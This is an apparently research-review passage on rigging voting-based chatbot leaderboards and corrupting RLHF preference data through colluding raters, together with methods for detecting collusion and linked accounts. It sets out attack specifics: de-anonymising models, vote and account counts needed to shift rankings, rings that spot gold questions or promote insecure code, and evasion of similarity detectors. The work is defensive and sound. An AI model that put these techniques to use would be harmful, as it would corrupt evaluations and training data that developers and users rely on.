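Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, compared careless voters with coordinated ones. They replaced up to 10% of 55,000 real votes, either with random votes or with votes for a chosen model. At 10%, the random votes moved one of three test models up five places, moved another down five and left the third where it was. The coordinated votes moved all three up by at least four places. Ten percent is 5,500 votes, or 11 accounts casting 500 each. This assumption is generous to the attacker, because the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the original comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues justify it by noting that the site shows new models more often.

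To manipulate a voting-based leaderboard, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer, because the site reveals the names only after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified the models with over 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attack on a leaderboard built from 1.7 million past votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts because the target model rarely came up. The attacker would need seven accounts if the site limited each one to 500 votes, or 412 if it limited each one to 500 prompts.

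*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) found that an attacker can raise a target model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by lowering a rival's score. With 20,000 extra votes, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared raised it by about four places on average, while using every comparison raised it by about ten. Casting 20,000 votes would take 40 accounts at 500 votes each. The paper also reports that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. In a more realistic test on a smaller leaderboard of 25 models, where the attacker sometimes misidentified models and other people were also voting, the average gain was three to five places.

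Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using 100,000 votes for 55 models. Some models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes from four accounts, and one rose 20 places with at most 10,000 votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so a rise of two or three places might take 100,000 votes from 200 accounts. The simulations assume that the attacker can identify the models, and nobody in these studies tried to change a live ranking.

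The simulations also included an attack in which every vote is honest. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. Prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th, and some models began to move in the rankings after only 500 such prompts. Because the votes are correct, checking their accuracy cannot detect the attack. The same could happen in preference training if raters write their own prompts, since a colluding group could fill the dataset with cases that favor the behavior it wants.

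### Defenses and the operator's response

Huang, Nasr and colleagues measure a defense by how much it adds to the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts or votes the attack needs, $m$ is the number the site allows per account, and $c_{\text{detector}}$ is the one-time cost of learning to identify the target model. With no defenses, one account is enough, actions cost almost nothing, and the attack costs about $440. Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and lowering the activity limit raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. If the site also ignored repeated prompts, each action would cost about $2.20, because the attacker would have to prepare a new prompt every time. The 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-ranked model to first would then cost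 about $450,000. Attackers who can recognize a model without preparing each prompt, such as its developer, might avoid most of this cost.

Checks on the votes themselves were less effective. Min and colleagues found that temporarily suspending accounts that kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Comparing each account with typical voters caught some of the other attacks but missed those that imitated ordinary voting. Discarding votes that contradicted past results still let their strongest attacks gain six or seven places. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who imitates the public ranking can be detected. Making the scores less accurate improves detection but also makes the leaderboard less useful.

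Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, which would limit what a model's supporters could gain by submitting many prompts in one language. They also tested a new scoring rule against developers who submit copies of other models to help their own. The rule cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the site's operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defenses. The site already had bot protection, limits on activity and a test for unusual voters, and it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA, another bot check. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got an automated program past the site's bot checks, submitted 100 prompts and voted "tie" each time to avoid affecting the ranking. The operators said in a note published with Huang, Nasr and colleagues'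 study in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the simulated attackers who imitated ordinary voters passed the kind of test the site used to detect unusual ones.

The operator now publishes its ranking code, part of its data and a log of changes to its methods (Arena, 2026). Outsiders can use these to repeat the calculations, but the published materials don't show whether two votes came from the same person. Arena's April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, and usually more. Two accounts casting 500 votes each could reach that minimum, and new models are shown more often than others. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, one family of models that was two days from release wrote 20% of the answers.

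## Detecting collusion from the answers

An operator can check two accounts for collusion by comparing their answers, even without knowing who controls the accounts. Honest raters often agree because one response is better or because they share habits, such as favoring long responses. Detection methods therefore look for more agreement than those causes would produce, and especially for raters who make the same mistakes.

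### Why shared mistakes matter most

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, worked out how much a shared mistake reveals. They studied data sources that copy facts from one another, but the calculation also applies to raters. Suppose one rater may be copying a share $c$ of another's answers and is otherwise right with probability $a$. Each question has $n$ wrong answers, and independent raters are equally likely to choose any of them. A question on which both raters are right multiplies the odds of copying by $1-c+c/a$. One on which they make the same mistake multiplies the odds by $1-c+cn/(1-a)$, and one on which they differ by $1-c$. With $a=0.8$ and $c=0.5$, the factors are:

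| What the two raters did | 50 possible wrong answers | One possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Same mistake | 126 | 3 |
| Different answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single shared mistake is strong evidence of collusion when raters have 50 wrong answers to choose from. It is weaker evidence in a preference pair, which has only one wrong answer, because two raters who are both wrong always make the same mistake. The evidence is weaker still if raters are often wrong. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example with 50 possible wrong values and two sources that are each right only 20% of the time, where one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. With one possible wrong value, the same formula would give 1.2. Copying from a good rater is also hard to detect because there are few mistakes to share, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points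 out.

The operator also needs to know which answers are mistakes. In the earlier panel, two honest raters are each right 90% of the time, and three accounts all submit the same coin toss. If the operator takes the majority's labels as the truth, the three copies never seem to make a mistake. The honest raters jointly oppose the coin on 41% of comparisons, so they appear to share many mistakes, and the operator would suspect the wrong people. Dong and colleagues estimate the true answers, each source's accuracy and the copying in turn, over several rounds. This can correct some early errors, but a ring that wins most of its panels could still distort the first round of estimates.

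### Raters who admitted copying

Few datasets identify real colluders, partly because people who confess may lose their pay. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) released one with their paper *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*. It contains ratings from 123 people who scored 20 products from 1 to 10 for a large e-commerce company. Of these, 36 later admitted colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11. They had not submitted identical ratings, presumably to avoid detection. The 30% share of colluders does not show how common collusion is, because the released data came from the part of the surveys where the company knew of collusion.

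KhudaBukhsh and colleagues detect colluders in three steps:

1. Subtract each product's average rating from every rating of that product. This leaves how far each person departs from the crowd.
2. Compare every two people by the cosine similarity of their departures, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

3. Flag any two people whose similarity is above 0.85.

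The similarity is 1 when two people depart from the average in the same pattern and about 0 when their departures are unrelated. Subtracting the averages first matters because honest people's ratings look alike if they merely agree that some products are better than others. In an excerpt with five people and five products, the raw ratings of the two honest people have a similarity of 0.84, which falls to −0.29 after the averages are subtracted. For the two most similar colluders, it falls from 0.98 to 0.66. That is below the threshold, but the excerpt has too few products for the method, and colluders make up most of its average. In simulations, the method was at least 99% accurate once each person had rated 25 products.

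On the full dataset, the method classified 93.5% of people correctly. It found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. These percentages imply that it flagged 42 people, six of whom had not admitted to colluding, and missed two colluders. Some of the six may have colluded without confessing. The percentages also imply 38 colluders in total, two more than the 36 reported.

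The copying distorted the products' average ratings even though the colluders apparently didn't care which products did well. The median error was 5.3%, and the largest was 17.9%. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues counted each detected group as one person with the group's average rating, the median error fell to 0.7% and the largest to 2.9%.

The dataset suited the method unusually well because the scale had ten points, tastes differed, and nearly everyone rated every product. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on questions with right answers, where it could mistake accurate raters for colluders. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, found this problem in a dataset of websites that workers had sorted into four content ratings. The method deleted many honest answers, and the final labels were less accurate than with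 no filtering.

Accurate raters often give identical answers without colluding. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time will give identical answers to ten questions with two options only 0.4% of the time, but two who are right 95% of the time will do so 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore delete repeated answers only if doing so substantially changes how closely the raters match the overall result. They found 21 groups of repeated answers in the website data and treated 11 as suspicious because removing them made the final labels more accurate. The gain in accuracy is a good reason to remove the answers, but it doesn't prove that anyone colluded.

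### PROCAP: a collusion probability for every two raters

Song and colleagues designed their method, PROCAP, for questions with right answers and for raters who collude only some of the time. It gives raters $i$ and $j$ a probability $H_{ij}$ of colluding on any one item. When they collude, they always submit the same label. Otherwise, each answers alone. The chance that they agree is therefore

$$P(\text{agree}) = H_{ij} + (1-H_{ij})\,p_{ij}$$

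where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that they would agree if they worked independently. If there are two labels and each rater is equally accurate on both, $p_{ij} = a_ia_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their accuracies.

Suppose two raters agree on 79% of items. If each is right 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% when working separately, so $H_{ij}$ is 0.5. But if each is right 88% of the time, they would agree on 79% without colluding. Whether their agreement suggests collusion therefore depends on their accuracies, so PROCAP estimates accuracy and collusion together. It uses a version of the Dawid-Skene model to describe how raters behave when they work alone.

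Treating raters two at a time allows someone to collude with different people on different items, and it avoids a search through every possible grouping. But a pool of 227 raters, the size of MultiPref's, contains 25,651 possible pairs of raters, and many would seem to collude slightly by chance. PROCAP therefore subtracts a penalty from the measure of fit:

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\frac{H_{ij}}{\tilde{H}_{ij}}$$

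Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of items that both raters labeled, $\tilde{H}_{ij}$ is a first estimate made without the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A first estimate of 0.02 gives $H_{ij}$ a weight of 50, and one of 0.5 gives it a weight of 2. The penalty therefore tends to shrink small estimates to exactly zero while changing large ones little.

Song and colleagues prove that, as the number of shared items grows, the probability that the method identifies exactly which pairs of raters collude approaches 1. The proof assumes that outside knowledge is enough to rule out false solutions, such as one in which all the honest raters are wrong. When choosing the final labels, PROCAP treats any answer that two raters probably colluded on as a guess, so duplicate votes have little effect.

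Song and colleagues tested PROCAP on simulated groups of ten raters, in which three or five colluded on all or about half of the items. The honest raters were right 70% of the time. When five raters submitted the same random guess on every item, majority voting and the models that assume independence were right only about half of the time. PROCAP was right more than 80% of the time if there were enough items. When the five submitted the wrong answer on every item, PROCAP failed too. It did much better when they did this on only about half of the items, because they then agreed with each other more than their separate error rates could explain.

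Agreement rates alone can still implicate the wrong raters. With the two honest raters and three copies, the true explanation is that the copies collude and the honest raters are each right 90% of the time. A false explanation is that the copies are always right, while the honest raters guess and collude with each other on 64% of items. Both predict the same agreement rate for every pair of raters. The true explanation requires three colluding pairs and the false one requires only one, so a preference for few colluders favors the false one. Against a ring like this, the true explanation requires fewer colluding pairs only if honest raters outnumber the ring. PROCAP starts its search by assuming that every rater is right 70% of the time. The simulated honest raters were right exactly that often, which probably helped PROCAP when honest raters and colluders were equal in number.

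Song and colleagues also ran PROCAP on four real datasets with two possible labels. Nobody knows whether any of these raters colluded. The number of pairs of raters that PROCAP flagged depended heavily on how it modeled independent work:

| Dataset | Pairs of raters | Flagged if all raters are equally accurate | Flagged if each has one accuracy | Flagged if accuracy also depends on the true label |
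|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two bird species apart | 741 | 446 | 305 | 0 |
| Recognizing ducks | 1,310 | 967 | 1,300 | 301 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,005 | 494 | 740 | 445 |
| Relevance of documents | 688 | 326 | 227 | 198 |

On the two bird species, the model that flagged nobody labeled 88% of the images correctly, while the better of the other two models reached 76%. The 446 apparent cases of collusion therefore probably came from people who confused the species in the same way.

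On the duck photos, giving PROCAP's most flexible model the true share of duck photos raised the accuracy of its labels from 60% to 91%, but also the number of flagged pairs of raters from 301 to 878. It's hard to believe that two thirds of the pairs colluded. Some of the photos showed geese or grebes, which many raters may have mistaken for ducks. If so, it was right to discount their agreement, but it would be wrong to conclude that they colluded. On the document task, the same model lowered accuracy from 72% to 65%.

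Song and colleagues also tried PROCAP on the admitted colluders, after grouping the ten-point ratings into four classes and treating ratings within one point of each other as equal. The more flexible models showed the true groups fairly clearly but also produced some false detections.

### How a group can recognize gold questions

Gold questions avoid much of this ambiguity because the operator already knows the right answers. Song and colleagues note that a few gold questions would easily expose a large ring that always submits wrong labels. But experts have to write the answers, and the operator has to pay raters for work that adds nothing to the dataset, so most projects have few gold questions and reuse them.

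Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that a colluding group can identify gold questions, the ones used to test raters. Each gold question goes to many more raters than an ordinary question does. By pooling what they have seen, group members can work out which questions keep recurring and are probably tests. They can then answer those carefully and rush the rest.

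The same researchers simulated such a group in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), using records from real projects. In the largest project, 230 people had given 76,183 answers, and 4.3% of the questions were gold. If all of them had pooled what they saw, they could have skipped about half the questions and still stayed above the 70% accuracy they needed to continue. Smaller groups gain much less, and Checco and colleagues estimate that a group with 10% of the workers would save almost no time.

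An experiment with 244 workers, who classified product reviews, also tested how people would use this information. Some workers saw a warning next to each gold question. They spent longer on those questions but didn't neglect the others, and their overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers who saw no warnings. Unreliable warnings made no measurable difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants knew that the warnings came from whoever had set the task, so a group that was trying to cheat might behave differently.

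The most direct countermeasure is to use more gold questions, but in one example, raising their share from about 4% to 12% would add 54% to the cost of the project. Checco and colleagues consider freshly generated gold questions ideal, though these take careful design. Keeping the same workers for longer also helps, because fewer people see each gold question. An operator can check whether workers are faster or less consistent on ordinary questions than on gold ones, but this may penalize honest people who work quickly. Showing the least-used gold questions first made almost no difference.

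Gold questions need an undisputed answer, so in RLHF they reveal little about how a rater judges contested pairs, where a ring has the most influence. A ring that promotes insecure code for one software library can also pass without recognizing any of the tests, as long as no gold question involves that library.

### How many comparisons two raters must share

Preference data give an operator much less evidence than the product ratings did. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites consistency rates of only 60% to 70% among raters at Anthropic and NVIDIA. Suppose that any two honest raters agree on 65% of the comparisons they share, and that the operator of a pool of 227 raters can tolerate about one false alarm among the 25,651 possible pairs. The table shows how many comparisons two ring members would have to share before the operator could detect them. At the numbers in the second and third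 rows, the operator has only an even chance of detecting them.

| Share of answers the two copy | How often they agree | Comparisons they must share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24 |
| Half | 82.5% | about 110 |
| 1% | 65.35% | about 290,000 |

Randomly assigned MultiPref raters would share only two or three comparisons, which is too few to detect collusion. Two honest raters who share three will agree on all of them 27% of the time. The ring in the last row coordinates only on its target, and no realistic amount of shared work would reveal it this way.

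KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' threshold of 0.85 would also miss most partial copying. On two-way choices, if raters' errors are otherwise independent and all comparisons are equally hard, two raters' similarity is roughly the share of answers they copy. Two colluding raters who copied half their answers would therefore score about 0.5.

An operator can combine the evidence from a whole group of accounts. Thirty accounts form 435 pairs, which in MultiPref would share about 1,100 comparisons in total. But the operator would first need a reason to suspect those thirty, because a pool of 227 raters contains too many possible groups of that size to test them all.

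The operator could also give every rater the same 24 comparisons. For 227 raters, that would take about 5,400 votes, or 14% of the roughly 40,000 in MultiPref. This would catch careless copying, but the shared comparisons have the same weakness as gold questions. Colluding raters who pooled the comparisons they had seen would notice that they had all received these 24, and could answer them separately and copy the rest.

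No one has tested any of the detectors described so far on preference data with a known ring of colluding raters. Outsiders would find it hard to arrange such a test because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model comes with fully open human preference data as of 2026.

### Raters who use the same chatbot

Two raters who clearly agree too often may never have been in contact, since both may have used a language model to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed answers written by language models, and about a third of those 44 named high similarity between workers as one of the signs.

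*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this when raters only choose between options. The operator asks a chatbot to judge the same comparisons, then groups the comparisons by the option the chatbot chose. Within each group, they measure how often two raters agree on the same comparison and subtract how often the raters' answers match on different comparisons.

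When the chatbot chooses the first answer, two raters who always copy the chatbot do too. Among these comparisons, they agree 100% of the time both on the same comparison and across different ones, so their score, the difference between the two rates, is zero. If the chatbot is right about 80% of these comparisons, and two honest raters are also each right 80% of the time, the honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same comparison, but their choices match only 56% of the time across different ones. The gap of 12 percentage points reflects what they noticed in the answers beyond what the chatbot's choice conveys.

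Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. After they adjusted for the answers of the operator's chatbot, people's answers were still more strongly related to each other than the models' answers were, as long as the operator and the cheating raters used the same model. An operator therefore has to guess which chatbot raters are using. The method works best against people who copy some answers and answer the rest honestly, and less well against people who form an opinion on each question and then decide whether to replace it.

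It also can't detect a ring whose members copy a person's answers, because the operator has no separate record of those answers. The members' agreement would look like human judgement and earn a high score.

### Telling a ring from a shared opinion

People with the same values also agree more than chance and accuracy would predict, and removing them changes which human preferences the data reflect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The half of raters who were less consistent across similar prompts gave scores 13.2 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would make a reward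 model better or worse.

A collusion detector that removes raters for answering too similarly could shift the results as much as a filter that removes them for inconsistency. Merging the suspected raters into one vote can shift the results almost as much as removing them. If 20 raters out of 100 share a minority view and an operator mistakes them for a ring, merging them reduces their share of the vote from 20% to 1.2%.

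Several kinds of evidence could help an operator tell the two groups apart, though they work better against rings that copy answers than against rings that agree on a rule:

| Evidence | Honest people with the same opinion | A ring that copies answers | A ring that follows an agreed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make the same mistakes on unrelated facts | No more than other raters | Yes | No more than other raters |
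| They choose differently when no partner has the same comparison | No | Often | No |
| They make the same choice when they see a comparison again in other words | Usually | Often not | Yes |

Sharing a political view gives people no particular reason to overlook the same arithmetic error in an answer about cooking, but copying from each other does. The second test extends an idea in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), which suggests looking for sources that are more or less accurate on the items they share with another source than on the rest. An operator could similarly compare a rater's votes with and without a suspected partner on the panel, since someone with a sincere opinion should vote the same way in both cases.

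Repeating a comparison is less conclusive, because honest people are often inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 16.7% of PluriHarms scores differed by more than 30 points between two prompts with the same meaning. They recommend checking whether opinions stay the same over time and when the wording or order changes, and whether they extend to related questions. These checks can show that a rater has no settled opinion, but not that the rater copied someone else's answers.

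Asking raters to explain their choices is probably no better. In an experiment by Wu, participants compared pieces of text, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people accept choices they never made, a rater's willingness to defend a choice is weak evidence that it was sincere.

The last column of the table is the hardest case. If thirty accounts agree to prefer one side of a political question, their answers can look exactly like those of thirty people who sincerely hold that view. Peer review has a similar problem: in simulations for *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), colluding reviewers who chose partners with similar research interests were very hard to detect from their requests for papers. With insecure code, a trusted expert can check which answer is better, but a political question may have no right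 answer. One person may also control all thirty accounts and sincerely hold the opinion. That person's opinion then counts thirty times, and only evidence about the accounts themselves, such as who opened them and where they log in, can reveal this.

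## Detecting linked accounts, as practised against fake reviews

In December 2004, three Amazon accounts each gave five stars to the same three software products. They all posted within four days, were among the products' first reviewers, and had reviewed nothing else. Each review looked ordinary, none copied another, and five of the nine had only "helpful" votes from other customers. In *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012) use this case to argue that a site should judge sets of accounts as well as single reviews.

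Fake reviewers' accounts keep turning up on the same products, because one fake review earns very little and the same people tend to write many of them. This overlap can reveal a group even when its members divide the work so that none seems unusually active. Reading the reviews more carefully doesn't help much, because paid writers try to sound authentic. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews*, the economist Brett Hollenbeck says this is why programs that look for fake wording perform poorly.

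### Groups that review the same products

Mukherjee and colleagues look for such groups in three steps:

1. List the accounts that reviewed each product, and find every set of two or more accounts that have at least three products in common.
2. Score each set on eight signals. These are how close together its members posted, how far their ratings departed from other people's, how similar their reviews were to each other, how much members repeated their own earlier reviews, how early they posted, what share of a product's reviewers they made up, how many members there were, and how many products they shared.
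3. Rank the sets with a method called GSRank, which passes suspicion between groups, members and products. A product becomes more suspicious if suspicious groups reviewed it, and an account becomes more suspicious if it reviewed such products. The scores go round until they stop changing.

The first step found 7,052 sets among 53,469 Amazon accounts. Many were innocent, since plenty of people review several Apple products, for example. Eight employees of two online shops then judged 2,431 of the sets and considered 38% to be spam. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.79, although earlier researchers had found single fake reviews very hard to label.

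GSRank ranked a spam group above an innocent one 93% of the time. The best method trained on the judges' labels did so 86% of the time, and methods that used only the wording of reviews or the behavior of individual accounts did so at most 74% of the time. However, the judges were given a list of common signs of fake reviews, including reviews posted close together, and GSRank uses some of the same signs. The 93% therefore measures agreement with judges who had been told about these signs and may have been wrong about some groups.

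### Accounts that act in lockstep

A Facebook Like is more similar to a preference label than a review is, because it has no wording to analyze. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that Facebook used to find fake Likes from only the accounts, the Pages they Liked and the times. The method looks for at least $n$ accounts that Liked the same $m$ Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within one short period. In practice, an account can miss a few of the Pages and still count.

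The search starts from one randomly chosen Like and collects the accounts that Liked the same Page at about the same time. It then finds other Pages that many of these accounts Liked at about the same time as each other, adjusts the time window for each Page to include more of the accounts, and drops accounts that no longer match. After a few rounds, the group usually stops changing. Facebook ran the search from thousands of starting points at once, because an attack could be anywhere.

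Every Page has its own time window, so a ring can't avoid detection by waiting between jobs. If the same accounts promote one Page in January and another in July, both Pages count towards $m$.

Beutel and colleagues give an example with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose someone with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 Pages immediately. All the accounts can Like the first four Pages, but after that only 19 can Like each of the others. This gives

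$$4 \times 1{,}000 + 96 \times 19 = 5{,}824$$

Filling one Page at a time yields part of a possible 100,000 Likes, and any further Likes have to arrive at fewer than 20 per Page per week. A cleverer plan might yield more, but nobody knows how much more. The question is a version of a mathematical problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved in general when Beutel and colleagues wrote.

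Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the method had caught in February 2013, and concluded that all 22 had produced Likes by deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions produced the Likes in 13 groups, and other malware, stolen passwords or trickery accounted for the remaining four. Most of the groups therefore probably contained real people's accounts, which would have passed an identity check.

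The check of 22 groups showed that false alarms were rare, but it didn't measure how many attacks the method missed. Beutel and colleagues measured this on artificial data with 20 planted attacks. A single run often missed attacks that only just met the limits, but it caught nearly all the accounts in larger attacks.

### Dense blocks and camouflage

A ring can try to look normal by also reviewing things it has no interest in. FRAUDAR, which Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, is designed to withstand this. It treats accounts and products as points, with a line for each review, and searches for a set $S$ of accounts and products with unusually many lines inside it. The density of a set is

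$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in}\ S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of accounts and products in the set, the sum covers every review by an account $i$ in the set of a product $j$ in the set, and $d_j$ is the total number of reviews that product $j$ has. A review of a product with 1,000 reviews counts about a third as much as a review of a product with four, because popular products naturally attract many of the same people.

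FRAUDAR starts with all the accounts and products and repeatedly removes whichever one contributes least to the total suspiciousness. It then returns the densest set that remained at any step.

Suppose four ring accounts each review the same four target products. To look normal, each also reviews two of eight honest products, with no overlap between the ring accounts' choices. Eight honest accounts each review two of the honest products, and each honest product gets two of these reviews. If every review counts as 1, the densities are:

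| Set | Reviews inside | Accounts and products | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 24 | 1.67 |
| The ring and its targets | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
| The same, without one ring account | 12 | 7 | 1.71 |

Honest accounts and products have at most three reviews each, while every ring account and target has at least four. FRAUDAR therefore removes all the honest ones first and returns exactly the ring and its targets. The logarithmic weights would not change this result, because every product here has three or four reviews.

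The camouflage fails because it adds lines outside the ring's block and doesn't change the 16 reviews inside it. Hooi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a review's weight depends only on the product. If the weight fell as an account wrote more reviews, the ring could look less suspicious by writing more.

Heavy camouflage can still cause FRAUDAR to flag honest products. If all four ring accounts reviewed all eight honest products, the densest set would be the four accounts and all 12 products, with a density of 3. FRAUDAR would still catch the ring, but it would also flag the eight honest products.

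The set that FRAUDAR returns always has at least half the highest density possible. This limits how much a ring can do without becoming conspicuous. Let $g_0$ be the density of the set that FRAUDAR returns, and suppose at least a share $\lambda$ of each target's reviews comes from the ring. A ring with $m_0$ accounts and $n_0$ targets can then have at most

$$2\,(m_0+n_0)\,g_0\,\log\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\lambda}+5\right)$$

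reviews of those targets. If it posted more, FRAUDAR would have to return a denser set than before. On data from the travel site TripAdvisor, 50 accounts promoting 100 listings would have to stay below about 100 reviews in total, or two per account. The limit is looser on sites where honest users already form dense blocks.

Hooi and colleagues also ran FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009. It flagged a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them present. Among sampled followers whose tweets were still available, 62% had advertised one of two services that sell followers. Labelers who weren't told which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts with similar numbers of followers. These results strongly suggest that most of the block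 was fraudulent, but not that every account in it was.

### Sellers whom researchers saw buying reviews

Most research on fake reviews relies on someone's judgement about which ones are fake. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, avoided this by watching Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Their assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews.

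The reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging about $6. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had already reviewed other products, and usually asked them to wait ten days before posting. They also gave out search terms instead of a link, so that reviewers would find the product as ordinary shoppers do. Like the instructions to the "ants" in the survey fraud, these precautions would defeat many checks that examine one account at a time.

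New reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars before falling back within two to four weeks. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. By then, sellers had already made the extra sales. A similar delay could be worse for an AI developer, because deleting labels from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them.

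In a follow-up, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, tested how well a program could recognize these products. They linked any two products that shared reviewers, then compared the 1,500 with 2,714 competing products. The program learned from 80% of the products and made predictions for the rest:

| Information used | How often a buyer of reviews ranked above a competitor | Share of buyers found |
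|---|---|---|
| Links through shared reviewers | 89% | 80% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 87% | 75% |
| Wording | 86% | 56% |
| Images | 59% | 34% |
| Everything | 93% | 83% |

The links did best, but only slightly better than the ratings and timing. The stronger reason to use them is that sellers can't easily change them. A seller can ask for different wording or a longer wait, but has to recruit from the limited number of people willing to write fake reviews. Some of the competitors may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing, which would make all the methods look less accurate than they are.

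He and colleagues then grouped 65,000 home and kitchen products without giving the program data on which sellers had bought reviews. Two groups, containing 3.4% of the products, held about 70% of those that the earlier program had classed as having bought reviews. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the earlier program had also learned to look for shared reviewers.

Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) show in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that outsiders can do similar work with public data. Their method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified separately. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. They estimate that nearly one in five of the five-star reviews in a 2023 Amazon dataset belong to patterns that strongly suggest recruitment, although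 honest reviews can fit such patterns too.

These recruited reviewers were people. Better AI-written reviews would make wording even less useful for detecting fakes, but they wouldn't affect a method that looks only at who reviewed what. AI programs that each ran a convincing account would be a more serious problem. If new accounts became cheap enough to use once and discard, a seller would no longer depend on the same small group of reviewers, and the links between products would disappear.

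### Shared tasks mean less when a platform assigns them

Reviewers choose what to review, so when the same accounts keep choosing the same products, that is some evidence that they are linked. Shared items are weaker evidence for raters, who often judge whatever the platform gives them. Under random assignment, about 40% of pairs of MultiPref raters would have at least three comparisons in common. The first step used by Mukherjee and colleagues would therefore flag more than 10,000 pairs as suspicious among only 227 raters. Their most useful signal was similar wording, and a preference label has no wording to compare.

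FRAUDAR has a different problem with panels. Suppose every rater judges $q$ pairs and every pair has $k$ raters. If a ring fills every seat on its panels and casts $V$ votes, those votes involve $V/q$ accounts and $V/k$ pairs. Counting each vote as 1, the density is

$$\frac{V}{V/q+V/k} = \frac{1}{1/q+1/k}$$

which doesn't depend on $V$. The whole dataset has the same density, so the ring doesn't stand out at all. With MultiPref's four raters per pair and about 176 pairs per rater, both densities are 3.9. A ring that took three of the four seats on each panel would have a density of only 2.9, even though it won every vote.

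Shared tasks again help detect linked accounts if raters can choose their tasks. In the earlier example, three ring accounts were on 333 panels together, far more than expected by chance. But friends who follow the same forum links would also share tasks more often than chance. The platform has to compare how often raters share tasks with how often its own assignment rules would put them together, and outsiders usually don't have the records to do this.

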